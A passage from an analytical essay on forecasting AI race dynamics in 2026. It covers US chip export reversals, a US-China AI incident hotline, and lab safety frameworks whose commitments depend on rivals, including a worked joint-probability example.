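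The restraint was also temporary. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and that month it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed a product by weeks. That decision is much stronger evidence about what OpenAI will sell than about how fast it will train the next model.

### Washington and Beijing

US policy on chip sales reversed within a year. In December 2025 the government partly lifted its export controls to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. alesziegler and others debated the decision on an effective altruism forum. By late November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China. It then also halted shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, after the US tightened its rules to stop Chinese users from using the chips through data centers abroad, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The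 Wire* (2026).

An equilibrium argument in which two states race for a decisive lead predicts the second policy but does not easily explain the first, because a state in such a race should not sell its rival the means to catch up. Adding Nvidia's revenue, or the hope of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips, to the US payoffs can make the argument fit the first policy too. But with enough such additions the argument would fit both policies, so it could no longer be used to forecast them.

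A direct forecaster would have looked at who was advising the president, what he wanted from the wider trade talks and how strongly Congress was objecting. The forecast would still have been hard, but these facts would have been a reason to avoid extreme probabilities, since a policy that depends on a few people can change when they change their minds. The forecaster would also have had to ask separately whether the US would allow chip sales and whether Chinese labs would get the chips, because the answers could differ. Bloomberg reported in November that Nvidia chips without approval for export to China were running in Chinese data centers linked to a company called Megaspeed.

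The September summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, led to steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. By October 2, however, The Star had run the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Before the talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had argued that an understanding would require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. The hotline is a good example because both countries gain if an accident isn't mistaken for an attack, and neither has to slow down or believe the other's promises.

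Bessent's forecast that "the Chinese won't pause" may be right, but it has not really been tested. The United States never offered to pause in return, so nobody has observed how China would respond to an offer. A government that races because it is sure its rival will race cannot find out whether the rival would have agreed to pause.

### How many cases are there?

These events provide far fewer than four independent cases. The pacing call, the accord and the shelved release all fell between September 12 and September 29, and involved many of the same executives reacting to the same Hugging Face incident and the same election. A single change that month, such as the incident never becoming public, might have changed all three. Adding the Fable order and US chip policy brings the total to about three cases, and those two depended on the same administration. A proper comparison of the two ways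 of reasoning might need about 200 cases.

The equilibrium arguments also included no probabilities. The July article predicted a difficulty without saying how likely it was, so it has no squared error to compare with those of FutureSearch's 29% or the expert panel's 25%. Forecasters of both kinds tended to leave out things that decided the outcomes, among them a safety test that failed, a classifier that satisfied officials, an antitrust problem and a president who liked voluntary agreements.

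### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some labs have published part of their strategy. The safety frameworks in which they promise safeguards for dangerous models include conditions about what other labs do.

- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
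- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) notes that some safeguards do little for society unless all the relevant developers use them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) makes a promise to delay development depend partly on whether Anthropic is leading the race.

Labs revise these policies, so a forecast has to use the version in force at the time. Labs can also adopt practices before writing them into policy. In November, Amodei described voluntary steps that Anthropic had already taken and hoped to formalize over time.

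The clauses are conditional strategies of the kind game theorists study, and a lab can learn something from them about how its rivals would respond to its choices. Because of these clauses, a forecaster can't predict each lab's choice separately. The forecast is still uncertain, since OpenAI's clause allows it to respond but doesn't commit it to doing so. Suppose each of two labs has a 95% chance of keeping its safeguards if the other does, and a 60% chance if the other doesn't. Those figures imply the following joint forecast.

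| | Lab B keeps safeguards | Lab B drops them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Lab A keeps safeguards** | 87.7% | 4.6% |
| **Lab A drops them** | 4.6% | 3.1% |

Each lab has about a 92% chance of keeping its safeguards. An analyst who treated the labs as independent would put the chance that both drop them at 0.077 × 0.077, or about 0.6%. The true figure is five times higher, and a government would want to know about both labs dropping their safeguards more than any other outcome.

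Having more rivals makes such a clause easier to trigger. If a lab has four competitors, and each has an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in the next year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A forecaster predicting whether OpenAI will keep its safeguards should therefore also consider the least careful lab in the industry, even if that lab has published no framework.

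Anthropic's condition works in the opposite direction, because it asks the leader to slow down. If three labs are nearly level, each can reasonably decide that it isn't clearly ahead, and then none has a duty to delay. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a race is also most dangerous when the competitors are nearly level. A forecaster needs to estimate the probability that Anthropic *believes* it is leading, and rival labs can change that probability by releasing a better model.

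Amodei set a similar limit for the whole country in September. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", since a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. If the lead is nine months, this limit rules out a delay of a year, and news of a strong Chinese model should lower the forecast of American restraint even if nothing has changed in American labs. This requires a conditional forecast of what one actor will do if another does something first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions of this kind among the remaining challenges. They are also hard to score, because only one of the conditions ever comes true.
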